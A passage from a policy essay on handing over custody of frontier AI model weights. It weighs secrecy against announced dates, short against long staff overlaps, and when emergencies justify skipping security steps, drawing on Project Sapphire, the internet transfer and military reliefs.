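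Los Alamos received only a copy of OpenAI's model weights, while OpenAI kept the original and control of its company. The delivery shows that a company can carry frontier weights by hand to a closed government site, but it reveals little about what happens to the less protected systems nearby. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that data-staging areas and collaboration tools around a laboratory's isolated networks often have weaker restrictions, and that each new partner gives attackers another way in.

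The better default is to transfer control without moving the weights. The new holder should move them only if it can't secure the present site, can't trust its owner, or must meet legal rules for classified work that the site can't satisfy. Even then, it may be able to leave the current model in place and train the next one at the new site. The old weights will be worth less to a thief by the time the new model is ready.

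### A secret or an announced date

Project Sapphire stayed secret until 23 November 1994, two days after the last flight. The planners were cautious because they believed Iran knew of the Ulba plant and worried that corrupt Russian officials might sell details of the transfer. They still told Russia, whose airspace the aircraft had to cross. Kassenova notes that three huge cargo planes landing at a provincial airport were hard to hide anyway.

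Secrecy also made the operation clumsier by keeping information from people who needed it. The after-action report records that the military agency supplying the interpreters learned the departure date only a week in advance. During the first week, night staff at a Pentagon office that the team was supposed to call had never heard of the project and couldn't get the codes for the secure phone. The secrecy also didn't stop some team members from discussing classified details at their hotel and calling home on local lines.

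The internet transfer had a different advantage. It was public, so opponents could sue before it happened. Four American states did, and on 30 September 2016, hours before the contract expired, a federal judge refused to block the transfer. Everyone therefore knew by the time of the switch that it could go ahead. If a government took over a lab in secret, the lawsuits would come afterwards, perhaps while each side had a copy of the weights.

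But an announced date also gives a spy a deadline. A lab could limit this problem by publishing the legal basis and time of the change in authority, while sharing the date and route of any shipment only with the few people who need them. Los Alamos announced its partnership about four months before the weights reportedly arrived. Staff and suppliers need to know when authority changes to follow the right orders, but almost none of them need the shipping details.

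The lab should finish its first inventory, freeze copying and start its outside logs before any announcement. If it waits, someone could make an extra copy in the days between the announcement and the inventory.

### A quick takeover or a long overlap

Army doctrine describes several ways to carry out a relief. Replacing every part of a unit at once is fastest but easier for an enemy to notice, while replacing the parts one after another is slower and leaves two units mixed together. Commanders choose according to the threat.

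A lab can more easily decide how long a handover should overlap if it separates access from advice. It is dangerous for outgoing and incoming staff to have access to the weights at the same time, so that overlap should last only days or weeks. Outgoing staff can keep answering questions for months without being able to copy anything. The Atomic Energy Commission did something similar in 1947 when it kept Army officers on loan, although many of them had more than an advisory role.

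American units in Iraq and Afghanistan often handed over in two stages. The incoming unit first watched the outgoing unit work, then did the job itself under the outgoing unit's supervision. A lab could end the second stage once the new team had, without help, restarted the model, dealt with a failed server and investigated a simulated theft. A fixed period would be simpler to plan, but it could end before the new team had seen anything go wrong.

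The one strong argument for a long overlap is that some problems appear only once a quarter or once a year, such as an expiring certificate that shuts down an alarm. Keeping former staff under contract as advisers would cover most of these problems at far lower risk than letting them keep their access.

### When an emergency justifies skipping steps

Delaying a move for hardening makes no sense if soldiers are approaching the present site. In the example above, a year of hardening stops being worthwhile once the risk at the present site exceeds about 5.8% a year. If the move adds a fixed 8 percentage points of risk, the limit is only about 2.8%. Both figures assume that the extra danger stays at the present site. An intruder in the lab's systems might follow the weights to the new site, so an intrusion is a poor reason to move.

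Credible reasons to hurry a transfer include an armed threat, a host government that has become hostile, and a bankruptcy that will soon leave nobody to guard the machines. Even then, freezing the model is often safer than moving it. Staff can shut down the servers in minutes, and if the keys are stored elsewhere, an attacker would get only encrypted files. But customers would lose the service, which could be dangerous if a hospital or an army depended on it.

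When a move can't wait, the lab can postpone the year of hardening, full background checks, the long rehearsal and most of the overlap, and work from a rough inventory of documents. But it should still name one person whose orders count, require two people for every copy, record each copy in a log that neither can alter, and keep a way to halt the transfer. None of these takes more than a few hours if the lab has prepared. The adviser who put FTX's cryptocurrency on a USB device at home may have had no better choice, but involving a second person and keeping a written record would have taken almost no extra effort.

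Changing the keys, removing old access and doing the audit can wait until the weights are safe, but the new holder can't skip them. The audit matters more after a rushed move because people will have improvised. The emergency order should set a deadline for each postponed step and expire unless a court or another outside body renews it. Anyone who wants to seize a model has a reason to declare an emergency. The Soviet coup plotters declared one in 1991, when they announced that Gorbachev was ill.
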